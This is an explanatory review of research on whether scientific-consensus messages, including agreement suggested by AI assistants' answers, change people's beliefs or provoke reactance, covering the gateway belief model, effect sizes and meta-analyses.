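# Whether AI Consensus Messages Change Users' Beliefs or Provoke Resistance

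## What an AI consensus message is and how its effects are measured

A consensus message is a statement that most or all of a relevant group, usually scientists, agree on a claim. Psychologists use these messages to try to narrow the gap between scientists and the public on questions where scientists largely agree but much of the public has doubts. Climate change is the standard example, and others include the safety of vaccines and of genetically modified (GM) food. Research on narrowing this gap began well before chatbots became common. People also put such questions to AI assistants, which are conversational systems, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok, that run on a large language model, a program that has learned to write text from very large amounts of it. An AI consensus message is a suggestion of agreement in an AI assistant's answer. The term is broader than "consensus message"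 because an assistant can suggest agreement without mentioning scientists.

Different kinds of answers from AI assistants may leave a user thinking that the safety of GM food is a settled question. An assistant might say that nearly all food scientists think GM food is safe to eat. The user might ask three different assistants and get a yes from each. Or a single assistant might answer "Yes, it is safe" without hedging or hinting that anyone has ever disputed it. The impression comes from a claim about experts in the first case, agreement among assistants in the second, and the assistant's tone in the third.

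Reports of expert agreement have been studied the longest, mostly in research that involved no AI. Kerr and Wilson (2018), in *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, showed psychology students in New Zealand a sentence stating that 97% of food scientists agree that GM food is safe. This is a factual claim about scientists' views, so it can be false even if the food is safe. Kerr and Wilson took the 97% from research on climate scientists to match their message about climate change, and they acknowledge that nobody had yet measured the figure for GM food. An AI assistant can write the same kind of sentence, and users can't quickly tell whether the percentage came from a survey or was made up.

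Agreement among AI systems is newer, and it is already a product feature. Model Council, an experimental mode in Microsoft's Copilot, runs one question through GPT and Claude models at once and adds a summary of where they agree and diverge. Two matching answers look like two independent pieces of evidence, but they may be closer to one. In a human group, as Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, each member is a separate source of knowledge. But anyone can set up several AI agents (programs that each take part in a conversation as a separate character) on the same data, and then the number of agents giving an opinion has no bearing on whether it is true. That number may still sway people. Social psychologists distinguish informational influence, where a person treats other people's views as evidence about the world, from normative influence, where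 a person goes along to fit in. It isn't obvious that a group of chatbots should exert either.

An answer that simply presents a claim as settled is the easiest kind of consensus message to overlook, because it doesn't mention agreement, and it is probably also the most common. When Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) generated answers for an experiment in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, they noticed that the language model left out words like "might" and "possibly" by default. They had to add such words themselves to express doubt, and they added "undoubtedly" to make other answers sound more certain. In its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) also favours clear answers on questions of fact, asking for answers that emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. For most moral questions, it asks the assistant to give context without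 taking a side.

These are different treatments, meaning things researchers give to some participants and withhold from others. Most experiments test only one. Kerr and Wilson varied a statement about experts, Song and colleagues varied the number of agents while keeping the arguments the same, and Wu and colleagues varied tone and detail. A result from one of these designs may not carry over to the others. Everyday answers combine the treatments, which makes their effects harder to separate. For example, "Yes. Major reviews have found no added health risk, and most scientists agree" contains evidence, a report of agreement and a confident tone, and any of them could be responsible for the answer's effect.

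### What researchers measure

"Did the message work?" is too vague a question to answer, because studies record at least seven different things. For the GM example they would look like this:

| Outcome | What a researcher might ask or record |
|---|---|
| Perceived consensus | What percentage of food scientists think GM food is safe? |
| Personal belief | How sure are you that GM food is safe? |
| Policy attitude | Should the government allow farmers to grow GM crops? |
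| Behaviour | Does the person buy the GM product, or sign a petition? |
| Trust in the source | How reliable is this assistant? |
| Felt pressure | Did the answer try to make up your mind for you? |
| Later unaided reasoning | How well does the person judge new claims next week, without AI? |

A message can raise perceived consensus without detectably changing personal belief, although researchers sometimes treat a shift in one as good news about the other. In the climate half of Kerr and Wilson's experiment, students who read that 97% of climate scientists agree raised their average estimate of the agreement from about 79% to 92%. The study detected no effect on their overall belief in human-caused climate change, which ended up almost identical to that of students who had read no message (5.47 against 5.44 on a seven-point scale).

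Policy attitudes are a further step removed from the message because they depend on values as well as facts. A person can accept that GM food is safe to eat and still oppose GM crops on environmental or economic grounds, so a safety message that doesn't change that opposition has not necessarily failed.

Researchers also cannot infer behaviour from attitudes alone. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models try to persuade people to sign real petitions, and recorded both support for the petition and actual signatures. Across the 15 versions of the conversation in their first study, the effect on attitudes had almost no correlation with the effect on signatures (0.05). These were persuasive conversations, not consensus messages, but the same caution applies to any study that measures only what people say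 they think.

Felt pressure has to be measured separately from belief, because a person can resent a message and still believe it. Researchers often use a short set of statements from the communication researchers Dillard and Shen, which *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video* reproduces. Participants rate how far they agree with statements such as "The message tried to make a decision for me." Separate items measure irritation, anger and negative thoughts. In *Polite But Boring* (2026), participants felt a greater threat to their freedom from a chatbot with a direct style than from a polite one (2.75 versus 2.00). *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) used separate scales for reactance and for trust in an AI assistant, since a user can find an assistant pushy and still rely on it.

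Short experiments miss the effect in the last row of the table. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people for a month as they sorted real news items from fake ones. Accuracy rose by 21% on average while the AI was helping, but by week 4 the same people's unaided accuracy on new items was 15.3% lower than at the start. This skill is called discernment, the ability to tell true claims from false ones, and researchers measure it as the difference in belief between the two. People can become more suspicious without becoming more discerning. If someone's belief in false headlines drops from 60 to 45 and their belief in true headlines drops from 70 to 55, the difference is still 10 points.

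### Control groups and effect size

People often give slightly different answers when researchers ask the same question twice, because they reconsider, guess what the study is about, or click on a slightly different part of the scale. A randomised experiment accounts for this by randomly assigning people to see the message (the treated group) or not (the control group). The two groups should then be alike on average in every other respect, so if their answers later differ by more than chance would readily explain, the message is the likely cause.

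In an invented example, participants rate from 0 to 100 how strongly they believe that GM food is dangerous. The average falls from 60 to 52 in the treated group, which reads that scientists consider GM food safe, and from 60 to 59 in the control group, which doesn't see the message. The message's effect is 8 − 1 = 7 points, because the control group's average dropped a point without it.

Whether 7 points is a lot depends on how much people differ to begin with. The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around the average; suppose it is 20. The effect size, d, is the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation:

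d = (8 − 1) / 20 = 0.35

Dividing the difference between group averages by the standard deviation gives Cohen's d, which allows results from different scales to be compared. In Kerr and Wilson's GM experiment, students who read the 97% message scored 4.37 on a seven-point scale of belief in GM safety, against 4.02 in the control group. The standard deviations were a little above 1, so d was about 0.3. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.35 means that the average person shown the message is less worried about GM food than roughly 64% of the control group. It does not mean that 35% of people changed their minds.

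Values of d from different studies may not be comparable, because some researchers divide by the standard deviation of people's scores and others by the standard deviation of their changes, which is often smaller. If the changes in the invented case had a standard deviation of 10, the same 7 points would give a d of 0.7. Sample size affects how precise the estimate is. With 100 people in each group, and comparing only the final scores, the 95% confidence interval around those 7 points runs from about 1.5 to 12.5. With 1,000 in each group, it runs from about 5 to 9. A small study that reports "no significant effect" may therefore have missed a real one.

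The control group also affects which explanations a study can rule out. Hackenburg and colleagues gave theirs a conversation with an AI on a neutral topic, so the novelty of chatting with a machine cannot explain their results. To isolate the effect of the sentence about agreement, researchers would need a control group that reads the same evidence without that sentence. Some AI experiments have no untreated group. Every trial in Wu and colleagues' experiment showed an AI answer, so the design can rank tones but cannot show how far beliefs would have moved without AI. All of Rani and colleagues' participants used the AI, so fatigue or fading interest may explain some of the later decline.

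### No effect, backfire and polarisation

Suppose that half the participants in the invented case trust food scientists and start at 40 on the danger scale, while the other half distrust them and start at 80. The control group's scores don't change. The message supports the view that GM food is safe, so a falling score is movement towards that view.

| Result in the treated group | Trusting camp | Distrustful camp | Final average | Final gap |
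|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 40 → 40 | 80 → 80 | 60 | 40 |
| Backfire in both camps | 40 → 45 | 80 → 85 | 65 | 40 |
| Wider gap, no backfire | 40 → 28 | 80 → 76 | 52 | 48 |
| Wider gap, backfire in one camp | 40 → 32 | 80 → 88 | 60 | 56 |

Backfire occurs when beliefs move away from the position a message supports. Polarisation, in one of its two senses, is a widening gap between groups. The third row shows that this gap can widen without any backfire, because both camps moved towards the message but one moved much further. In the fourth row, the average is the same as if nothing had happened, so a researcher would notice the effect only by looking at the camps separately.

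*Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* notes that researchers on climate messages also use "backfire" to mean growing political polarisation. Backfire and polarisation sometimes coincide. *Social Sampling and Expressed Attitudes* cites an experiment in which information about the scientific consensus on global warming backfired only among strong supporters of unregulated free markets, which is the pattern in the fourth row. But backfire has not held up well as a general account of how people respond to corrections. Nyhan (2021), in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, argues that later research and media coverage generalised too far from an early finding, and that corrective information usually makes beliefs at least somewhat more accurate. Wack, Allan and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing How Fact-Checks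 Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments*, looked for backfire after fact-checks of false Olympic rumours and found none (d = 0.048). They did find a small increase in how widely participants thought their fellow citizens believed the rumours (d = 0.125), but this is a side effect on a different outcome.

Individual movement away from a message is weaker evidence of resistance than it looks. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, participants moved against the AI's position in 19.3% of trials, but some of them had misread which side the AI was on. The figure falls to 12.2% when movement is measured against the position participants thought the AI had taken. Random variation in where participants set the slider will account for some of the rest.

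The other sense of polarisation concerns individuals, who become more polarised when they move towards the ends of a scale. Song and colleagues measure it as distance from the midpoint, which is 3.5 on their six-point scale. Someone who moves from 5 to 6 becomes more polarised, while someone who moves from 2 to 4 becomes less polarised despite changing sides. This kind of polarisation can be healthy. In Wu and colleagues' fact-checking task, where the AI was always right, beliefs moved towards the extremes as people read its answers and became surer, and the share of correct judgements rose from 63.3% to 80.0%.

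### Three views of what happens

Researchers disagree about which of these outcomes to expect. According to the gateway belief model, many people underestimate how far experts agree, and correcting that estimate also changes their own beliefs. Reactance theory predicts that someone who hears that a question is closed may feel pushed and respond with anger and counterarguments. A third view is that users defer too readily and follow an AI answer even when it is wrong, which researchers call overreliance. These effects can occur together, since one user might raise their estimate of expert agreement, dislike the tone, and copy the answer anyway. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports a similar combination. Participants resisted wording that they took to be AI-generated, but they also drifted towards whatever was close to the group's norm, and this drift grew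 stronger as AI agents made up more of the group.

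## The case that reported agreement changes minds

Most people can't check climate science for themselves, so their beliefs about it depend partly on what they think scientists believe. In *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (2015), van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues cite a 2014 survey in which only 12% of Americans put the agreement among climate scientists at 90% or higher, when it is actually at least 97%.

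### The gateway belief model

The gateway belief model is a chain of effects:

message → perceived consensus → personal beliefs and worry → support for public action

In the gateway belief model, a person who reads that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change raises their own estimate of that agreement. The higher estimate makes them more certain that climate change is happening and that humans cause it, and more worried about it. These changes make them more willing to support public action. Van der Linden and colleagues call perceived consensus a gateway because, in the model's strict form, the message changes beliefs only by changing perceived consensus.

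They tested the chain on 1,104 Americans from an online panel, with quotas to match the national population. At the start and end of a survey, participants estimated the level of scientific agreement on climate change and gave their own views. In between, most of them saw one of eleven versions of the consensus message, which included plain text, a pie chart and metaphors. The analysis pooled all eleven and compared them with a control group. Across the whole sample, including the control group, the average estimate of agreement rose from 67% to 80%. Belief that climate change is happening rose by 3.9 points on a 100-point scale, belief that humans cause it by 4.0, worry by 4.5 and support for action by 1.7.

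To find out how much of this came from the message, the researchers fitted a path model, a set of linked regressions that estimates how far each change goes along with the next. Seeing a message raised perceived consensus by 12.8 points relative to the control group. The rest follows by multiplying along the chain:

- Belief that climate change is happening: 12.8 × 0.12 ≈ 1.5 points
- Belief that humans cause it: 12.8 × 0.15 ≈ 1.9 points
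- Worry: 12.8 × 0.07, plus small contributions from the two beliefs, ≈ 1.3 points
- Support for action: (1.5 × 0.08) + (1.9 × 0.08) + (1.3 × 0.19) ≈ 0.5 points

So a 13-point correction to people's estimates of how many scientists agree leads to a change of only one or two points in belief and half a point in support for action. The model's supporters expect the effect to shrink this way because each step passes on only part of the previous change.

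In *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* (2017), the Yale law professor Dan Kahan reanalysed the same data and reported that people who saw a message did not differ significantly from the control group in their beliefs about climate change or their support for action. He argued that a badly specified path model had hidden this. The two results can be reconciled. If the researchers spread participants evenly over the eleven messages and the control, the control group had only about 90 people, far too few to detect a difference of one or two points.

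But Kahan's objection exposes a weakness in the later links. The researchers randomly assigned who saw a message, so the message clearly caused the rise in perceived consensus. They did not randomly assign the rise itself, so the evidence that it changed beliefs is a correlation between two changes in the same person. Some people may be more willing to revise all their answers after reading something scientific, which would produce the same correlation.

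Van der Linden and colleagues also tested whether the message drove the parties apart and found that it brought them closer together. Republicans responded more strongly than Democrats, although this may be because Democrats' estimates were already higher and had less room to rise. *The gateway belief model*, a later experiment with 6,301 Americans, again supported the claim that changes in perceived consensus lead to changes in beliefs and worry.

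### Larger tests and other subjects

Nearly all the early evidence came from the United States and a few other rich countries. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, including van der Linden (2024), randomly assigned 10,527 people on six continents to read the 97% message, a longer message or a control text. Before reading anything, 72% of participants underestimated the consensus, and the average estimate was 12 points too low. The gap ranged from 8 points in the German sample to 21 in the Chinese one.

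| Outcome of the 97% message | Effect size (d) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived consensus | 0.47 | 0.41 to 0.52 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.12 |
| Belief that humans cause it | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.15 |
| Worry | 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.10 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.08 |

The average reader of the message scored higher than about 68% of the control group on perceived consensus (d = 0.47), but higher than only 54% on belief in human causation (d = 0.10). These effects are close to those from earlier meta-analyses (pooled results of many studies), which Većkalov and colleagues put at 0.56 for perceived consensus and 0.09 to 0.12 for personal attitudes. The samples were not representative, since two-thirds of participants had a university degree and four-fifths lived in towns or cities, but the effects on belief barely varied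 between countries.

The most disputed part of the case is whether the message increases policy support. Većkalov and colleagues found weak evidence against an effect and concluded that a single message is not enough to change people's preferences on major policies. Rode, Remshard and colleagues (2025) reported more favourable results in *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model*. They combined nine studies with 12,975 participants in one path model and found significant effects at every step, through to support for action.

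These findings conflict less than they seem to, because in both the effect of one message on policy support is tiny. The 2015 coefficients imply a gain of half a point in support. If the standard deviation of such answers is around 25 points, which is plausible for a 100-point scale, that is a d of 0.02, the same as the 27-country estimate. Researchers comparing two groups would need about 39,000 people in each to detect such a small difference reliably. A path model can detect it with far fewer people, but only by assuming that the correlations in the middle of the chain are causal.

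Presenting a consensus statement in a more natural setting doesn't seem to increase its later effects on other attitudes. Rode, Iqbal and colleagues (2021) tested 1,048 participants, comparing a news article containing the statement with the article alone, the statement alone and a control. The statement raised perceived agreement about as much inside the article as on its own, and it didn't change other attitudes to climate change in either form.

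Messages seem to have the most effect when people most underestimate the agreement. The longer message in the 27-country test added that 88% of climate experts consider climate change a crisis. Participants had already guessed this figure to within about 4 points on average, and the addition had no effect on their belief in a crisis, their worry or their support for action. The gap was much larger for GM food in Kerr and Wilson's study. Their students first guessed that 57% of food scientists consider it safe, and the 97% message raised their estimate to 87%. That 30-point rise, compared with 13 points for climate change, may explain why only the GM message detectably changed beliefs. However, Kerr and Wilson note that two earlier studies by Graham Dixon, which put the agreement at 90%, found no overall effect on beliefs about GM food.

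### When perceived consensus falls

If perceived consensus is a gateway to belief, lowering it should weaken belief. Kerr and Wilson also told some students that only 63% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. These students' average estimate of the consensus fell from 79% to 67%, about as much as the estimate rose in the 97% group, but their own belief in human-caused climate change stayed the same.

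Outright misinformation did more damage. *The gateway (mis)belief model* (Logemann, Rode and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed two older experiments that used the Oregon Petition, a debunked document claiming that more than 31,000 American scientists reject human-caused climate change. In the larger experiment, 755 people either saw the petition or solved a word puzzle. After adjusting for earlier answers, perceived consensus was 63% among those who saw the petition and 72% among the rest. The petition also reduced belief that climate change is happening, belief that humans cause it, and worry about it, and lowered support for action from 5.44 to 5.24 on a seven-point scale. In the smaller experiment, all 207 participants read the true 97% figure, and half of them saw the petition a week later. It lowered perceived consensus from 90% to 83% and slightly weakened belief that climate change is happening,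 but did not significantly change belief in human causation, worry or support for action.

The evidence for the chain itself was weaker. In the larger experiment, people whose perceived consensus fell also tended to reduce their support for action, but the fall was not associated with changes in their climate beliefs or worry. In the model, perceived consensus affects support only through those beliefs and feelings, so the data support the proposed order of the steps less well than the idea that perceived consensus matters. When Logemann and colleagues pooled the two experiments with a third study, they did find links between perceived consensus and both belief in human causation and worry. Both experiments had mostly liberal samples, whose climate views may be harder to change.

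*Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* provided the larger dataset and also tested showing people the consensus message and the petition together. The petition largely cancelled the message's effect, but warning people about the misinformation preserved up to two-thirds of it.

### Why agreement should persuade a reasonable listener

Following expert opinion can look like laziness, and psychologists often describe it as a mental shortcut. It can also be good reasoning. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows when it is. In its simplest form the rule uses odds:

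odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose experts say "yes" 90% of the time when a claim is true and 30% when it is false. One expert's "yes" then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. For a listener who thought the claim was as likely to be true as false, the odds rise from 1 to 1 to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. If a second expert independently reaches the same answer, the odds triple again to 9 to 1, or 90%.

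A listener who thinks experts would say "yes" whether or not a claim is true learns much less from their agreement. If that listener thinks experts have a 95% chance of saying "yes" when the claim is true and a 90% chance when it is false, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.06.

| Experts who say "yes" | Starts at 50%, ratio of 3 | Starts at 10%, ratio of 3 | Starts at 50%, ratio of 1.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
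| 1 | 75% | 25% | 51% |
| 2 | 90% | 50% | 53% |
| 3 | 96% | 75% | 54% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 96% | 57% |

The sceptic in the third column starts out much less sure, but after five experts is as sure as the first listener was after three. The belief of the listener in the last column hardly changes. With a ratio of exactly 1, even a thousand experts would make no difference. Two people can therefore hear the same report of agreement, reason correctly, and still reach very different conclusions because they disagree about the experts.

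In this example, experts say "no" 10% of the time when the claim is true and 70% of the time when it is false, so one "no" divides the odds that the claim is true by seven and cancels almost two "yes" answers. This may partly explain why small minorities of dissenters matter so much in practice. Logemann and colleagues cite an experiment in which support for environmental policy was lower when people read that 80% of scientists agreed than when they read that 98% did.

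The multiplication also assumes that experts make mistakes independently. But scientists read the same journals and often use the same data, so the hundredth "yes" adds much less evidence than the first. The same problem applies to AI assistants trained on overlapping text. A reasonable listener should give 97% agreement a good deal of weight, but less than the formula would give to 97 separate investigations.

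### What agreement tells people about the experts

If a listener assumes that experts say "yes" to true claims 90% of the time, the listener should expect about 90% of them to agree on a true claim. A report of 97% agreement is higher than expected, whether or not the claim is true. The experts may be better at recognizing the truth than the listener assumed, or they may say "yes" too easily.

Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from and about scientists*, tested whether people draw such conclusions in a nationally representative sample of 2,545 Americans. Participants imagined that a survey had found that 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed that humans are causing climate change. At each level, they rated from 0 to 100 their own belief in human-caused climate change, the scientists' skill (the chance that an unbiased scientist would find the truth) and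 the scientists' bias (the chance that a scientist would express an opinion regardless of the evidence).

Among the 847 people who received no other information, belief rose by 0.24 points for each extra point of agreement, or about 11 points between 50% and 97%. For each extra point, the perceived skill of the scientists who agreed also rose by 0.15 points, and their perceived bias by 0.11. The average participant took strong agreement as a sign of both competence and partisanship, which is sensible because either could produce it. Orchinik and colleagues estimate that these judgements about scientists accounted for 45% of the message's total effect on belief, with skill mattering most. The share was 40% and 9% in two further samples, so its true size is uncertain.

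The averages also hide the 26% of participants whose belief generally fell as agreement rose. When agreement rose from 97% to 99%, 54% lowered their belief. This might suggest that near-unanimity looks suspicious, but it could also be noise, because a two-point step should raise belief by only half a point, and small random movements of the slider would push almost half of people downwards anyway. Participants also rated all five levels of agreement in one survey, which makes the differences easy to notice, whereas someone who reads a real consensus message sees only one number.

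Orchinik and colleagues then gave some participants a paragraph on the long history and foundations of climate science. It raised the agreeing scientists' perceived skill by about 2 points and belief in human-caused climate change by 2.4 points, on top of the effect of the agreement itself. A paragraph on how scientific institutions guard against bias had a less certain effect on belief, and neither paragraph reduced perceived bias much.

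A 2026 experiment with roughly 1,600 American Democrats and Republicans compared how people respond to agreement among scientists and agreement within their own party. Each participant guessed what share of one group (scientists, their own party or the other party) supports expanding nuclear energy, then read the real figure and guessed again. The scientists' figure, 65%, raised estimates by about 9 points relative to the party figures. The own-party figure had an estimated effect of about −7 points. Conservatives, unlike the Republicans in the 2015 climate experiment, raised their estimates of scientists' support less than liberals did. People who revised their estimates upwards tended to end up with less favourable attitudes to nuclear power.

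The experiment is a poor test of consensus, so that last result is only weak evidence against the gateway belief model. With the ratios used above, 13 experts saying "yes" and 7 saying "no", which is 65% agreement, are weaker evidence than a single expert saying "yes". Support for building power stations is also a policy preference, not a factual claim that scientists can be right about. The party comparison has a similar flaw. Polls at the time put support at 60% among Republicans and only 39% among Democrats, so the true figure for a participant's own party could easily be lower than they had guessed.

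### Correlation without a causal effect

People who think scientists agree about vaccines also tend to trust vaccines. In a survey of 699 Polish adults in December 2021, Czarnek and Kossowska (2024, *Strong correlational but no causal evidence*) found a correlation of 0.69 between perceived consensus on the safety of COVID-19 vaccines and belief that they work, which is very high for survey research. If perceived consensus caused that belief, raising perceived consensus should have had a large effect on it.

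Their two experiments found no consistent effect. In the first, with 612 people, a message that 97% of medical scientists consider the vaccines safe raised perceived consensus by about 9 points, and roughly 6 points of that remained a week later. Ten of the twelve comparisons on vaccine attitudes showed no significant effect, and the other two did not form a pattern that fitted the model. In the second, with 1,051 people, the message raised perceived consensus by around 10 points but did not detectably change beliefs, worry, policy support or the intention to get a first dose or a booster. The message also provoked some irritation, but this does not appear to explain the lack of an effect.

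The strong correlation probably has other causes. Trust in scientists was just as strongly correlated with perceived consensus (0.69) and even more strongly with belief in the vaccine (0.72), so trust may produce both. Some people may also assume that scientists agree with what they already believe.

Timing probably matters too. By then Poles had been arguing about these vaccines for months, and nearly half the population was still unvaccinated even though doses were free and plentiful. Czarnek and Kossowska suggest consensus messages may work better early in a crisis, before people have made up their minds. They also point to an experiment by Bartoš and colleagues in which learning that 90% of doctors consider the vaccines safe increased actual vaccinations. People may care more about the views of doctors, whom they meet, than those of medical researchers.

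If perceived consensus and belief are already correlated for other reasons, a message that raises perceived consensus can appear in a path model to raise belief too. In the second Polish experiment, among participants who had not given their views beforehand, the model found indirect effects on attitudes through perceived consensus, even though the message and control groups' attitudes did not differ significantly. Czarnek and Kossowska declined to count this as evidence that the message worked. Kerr and Wilson had a similar result for climate change, where the indirect effect was 0.16 points on a seven-point scale while the actual difference between the groups was 0.03, but they read it as support for the gateway belief model.

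### Asking for beliefs before the message

Many of these studies ask people what they think, show them the message and ask again. The first round of questions, or pretest, may change the result. Someone who has just guessed 70% agreement and reads that it is 97% knows they were wrong, and can probably see what the researchers want to find out. That might make the message more effective, but having just stated an opinion might also make people reluctant to change it.

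Chinn and Hart (2021), in *Effects of consensus messages and political ideology on climate change attitudes*, found that consensus messages had no significant overall effects on climate outcomes without a pretest. They concluded that experiments should better reflect the real world, where people aren't surveyed before they read the news. Landrum, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Influences of study design on the effectiveness of consensus messaging*, tested messages about medicinal cannabis and chronic pain, and also found that a pretest altered the messages' effect. Participants' views often shifted in an unexpected direction: all three groups, including the one that saw no consensus message, became less convinced that cannabis is an effective treatment.

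But a pretest lets researchers subtract the large differences between people that existed before the study, so they can detect smaller effects. In their second experiment, Czarnek and Kossowska randomly gave the pretest to about half the participants. The margin of error for the message's effect on vaccine beliefs was nearly twice as large in the half without one, and they would have needed about three times as many people to make up for that. A study without a pretest can therefore miss a small effect, which may partly explain Chinn and Hart's result. Czarnek and Kossowska found no sign that the pretest changed how people responded to the message, which counts against the idea that it creates the effect.

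The 27-country test avoids much of the problem because its groups were large. With roughly 3,500 people in each, Većkalov and colleagues could compare beliefs after the message without relying on changes within each person, and they still found small effects. But every participant had estimated the level of scientific agreement shortly before reading the true figure, which few people do before asking an AI assistant a question.

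## The case that reported agreement provokes resistance

Some researchers suspect that consensus messages have such small effects on belief partly because they annoy people. Someone who doubts that GM food is safe, and then reads that 97% of food scientists think it is, may feel that the writer wants to end the discussion. Reactance theory explains the annoyance as a defence of a threatened freedom, in this case the freedom to form an opinion.

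### Brehm's theory

The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed reactance theory in 1966. It describes a sequence of four steps:

1. A freedom. The person believes they are free to do or think something. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* lists the freedoms that persuasion can threaten: to hold an attitude, to change it, and to avoid committing to any position.
2. A threat. Someone seems to be restricting that freedom. A command does this openly, but signs that a speaker wants to persuade can be enough. The more the freedom matters to the person, the greater the threat.
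3. Arousal. The person enters an unpleasant state that motivates them to get the freedom back.
4. Restoration. They may do the forbidden thing, argue against the message in their head, or think less of whoever sent it.

The forbidden option can also become more attractive. Schumpe and Leander (2025), in *Rebels for a reason*, cite research in which age limits made video games more appealing to the young people they were supposed to protect. They also cite evidence that reactance is stronger just before a restriction takes effect than afterwards, when resisting is pointless. Resisting pressure on an opinion never becomes pointless in this way, because nobody can stop a reader from disagreeing.

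This theory doesn't quite fit consensus messages, because a statement like "97% of food scientists consider GM food safe" doesn't tell anyone to do anything. Reactance occurs only if readers infer a threat, perhaps by taking the statement to mean that no reasonable person still has doubts. Readers who already think GM food is safe have little reason to take it that way, because it agrees with them. So the theory predicts reactance mainly among people who disagree with the message and care about the subject.

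### Measuring reactance

Researchers can't observe a motive directly. Schumpe and Leander note that the motivational part of reactance theory remains largely an assumption, because most studies measure feelings and thoughts instead. In Dillard and Shen's approach, reactance is anger combined with negative thoughts, and a person's score is the average of their answers on both. Researchers score perceived threat to freedom separately, because in the theory it comes before reactance.

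Dillard and Shen treat the anger and the thoughts as intertwined parts of one response. *Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions* cites a meta-analysis of 20 studies that supported this model over the alternatives. But the score can't easily separate reactance from ordinary disagreement, because someone who thinks a message is false will probably have negative thoughts about it whether or not they feel pressured.

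*Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), published in the January 2026 issue of *Human Communication Research*, is the most recent broad summary and covers 33 studies. Most of its comparisons are between forceful and milder wordings. Forceful wording was associated with more anger (r = .21), more negative thoughts (r = .17) and more reactance overall (r = .20). People who were angrier were less persuaded (r = −.23), as were people with more negative thoughts (r = −.18). Reactance did not differ significantly between messages that stressed the gains from following advice and those that stressed the losses from ignoring it.

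These correlations are small. Squaring a correlation (r), which runs from −1 to 1, gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with the other, so an r of .20 accounts for 4% of the differences in reactance. With groups of equal size, it corresponds to a d of about 0.4, which means the average reader of the forceful version shows more reactance than about 66% of those who read the mild one. The correlation between anger and persuasion is −.23. If scores follow bell curves and participants are split into an angrier half and a calmer half, about 43% of the angrier half would be more persuaded than the typical participant, compared with 57% of the calmer half.

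Multiplying along the chain, as in the gateway belief model, gives a rough estimate of how much forceful wording reduces persuasion by making people angry. The result is .21 × −.23 ≈ −.05, or a d of about −0.1. That is close in size to the gain in personal attitudes from a typical consensus message, so a badly worded message could plausibly cancel out its own benefit. But this estimate has the same weakness as the gateway belief model. Researchers randomly assigned the wording but not the anger, and people who already disliked the advice may have been both angrier and harder to persuade.

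*Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026) describes a second meta-analysis, by Ma, Ebesu and Dillard, that looked more closely at wording. It combined 35 studies of health messages, with 10,658 participants. The forceful messages used phrases like "must" and "have to", absolute claims, exclamation marks or statements that the reader had no choice. Milder ones used words like "could" and "consider". People felt more threatened by the forceful messages, but adding more forceful features did not predict a stronger reaction. Many experiments changed several features at once, so it isn't clear which matter most. The link between reactance and persuasion was again weak, and results varied a lot between studies.

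Anger at a message doesn't always change what people do, either. Krpan and Dolan ran three studies of commanding messages about COVID-19, prompted by the British government's "You must stay at home!" People found the commands threatening and felt angry about them. The messages affected people's intentions to comply, but Krpan and Dolan found no evidence of reactance in what people did.

### Do consensus messages cause reactance?

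"97% of climate scientists agree" is a much milder message than "you must stay at home", and researchers disagree about whether it causes reactance at all. *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives* (Rode, Dent and Ditto, 2022) describes the dispute. In 2019, Ma, Dixon and Hmielowski reported that a climate consensus message raised reactance among people who doubted that climate change was happening, particularly Republicans. In their analysis, this reactance reduced support for climate policy among Republican and Independent sceptics who read the message. The message could also have affected support in other ways, and it remains unknown whether these sceptics' support fell overall.

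Van der Linden and colleagues looked for the same pattern among 6,301 Americans and didn't find it. People who questioned climate change were more likely to call the 97% message manipulative, but this was true in every experimental group, so reading the message doesn't seem to have caused their suspicion.

Chinn and Hart then combined procedures and questions from the two earlier studies in a paper published online in 2021 and in print in 2023. People who read a consensus message reported more reactance than people who saw no message, and the difference came mainly from Republicans. Chinn and Hart warned that these messages might harden opposition to climate action. Van der Linden and colleagues replied that the difference between the parties was small. The comparison also can't show whether the reported agreement caused the reactance, since any message about climate change might have done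 the same. *When Visual Communication Backfires* raises the possibility that conservatives find all persuasive messages more constraining because they value personal autonomy more.

None of these studies reported the message's overall effect on climate attitudes, but Rode and colleagues estimated the effect of consensus messages by pooling 20 American samples with 19,200 participants. If reactance were a serious problem, consensus messages should have moved conservatives away from the scientific position, or at least influenced them less than other climate messages did. On average, consensus messages moved attitudes slightly towards the scientific position (0.09, on a scale equivalent to d). The estimate was 0.11 for liberals, 0.08 for moderates and 0.06 for conservatives. Other kinds of climate message had an effect of 0.08 on both liberals and conservatives.

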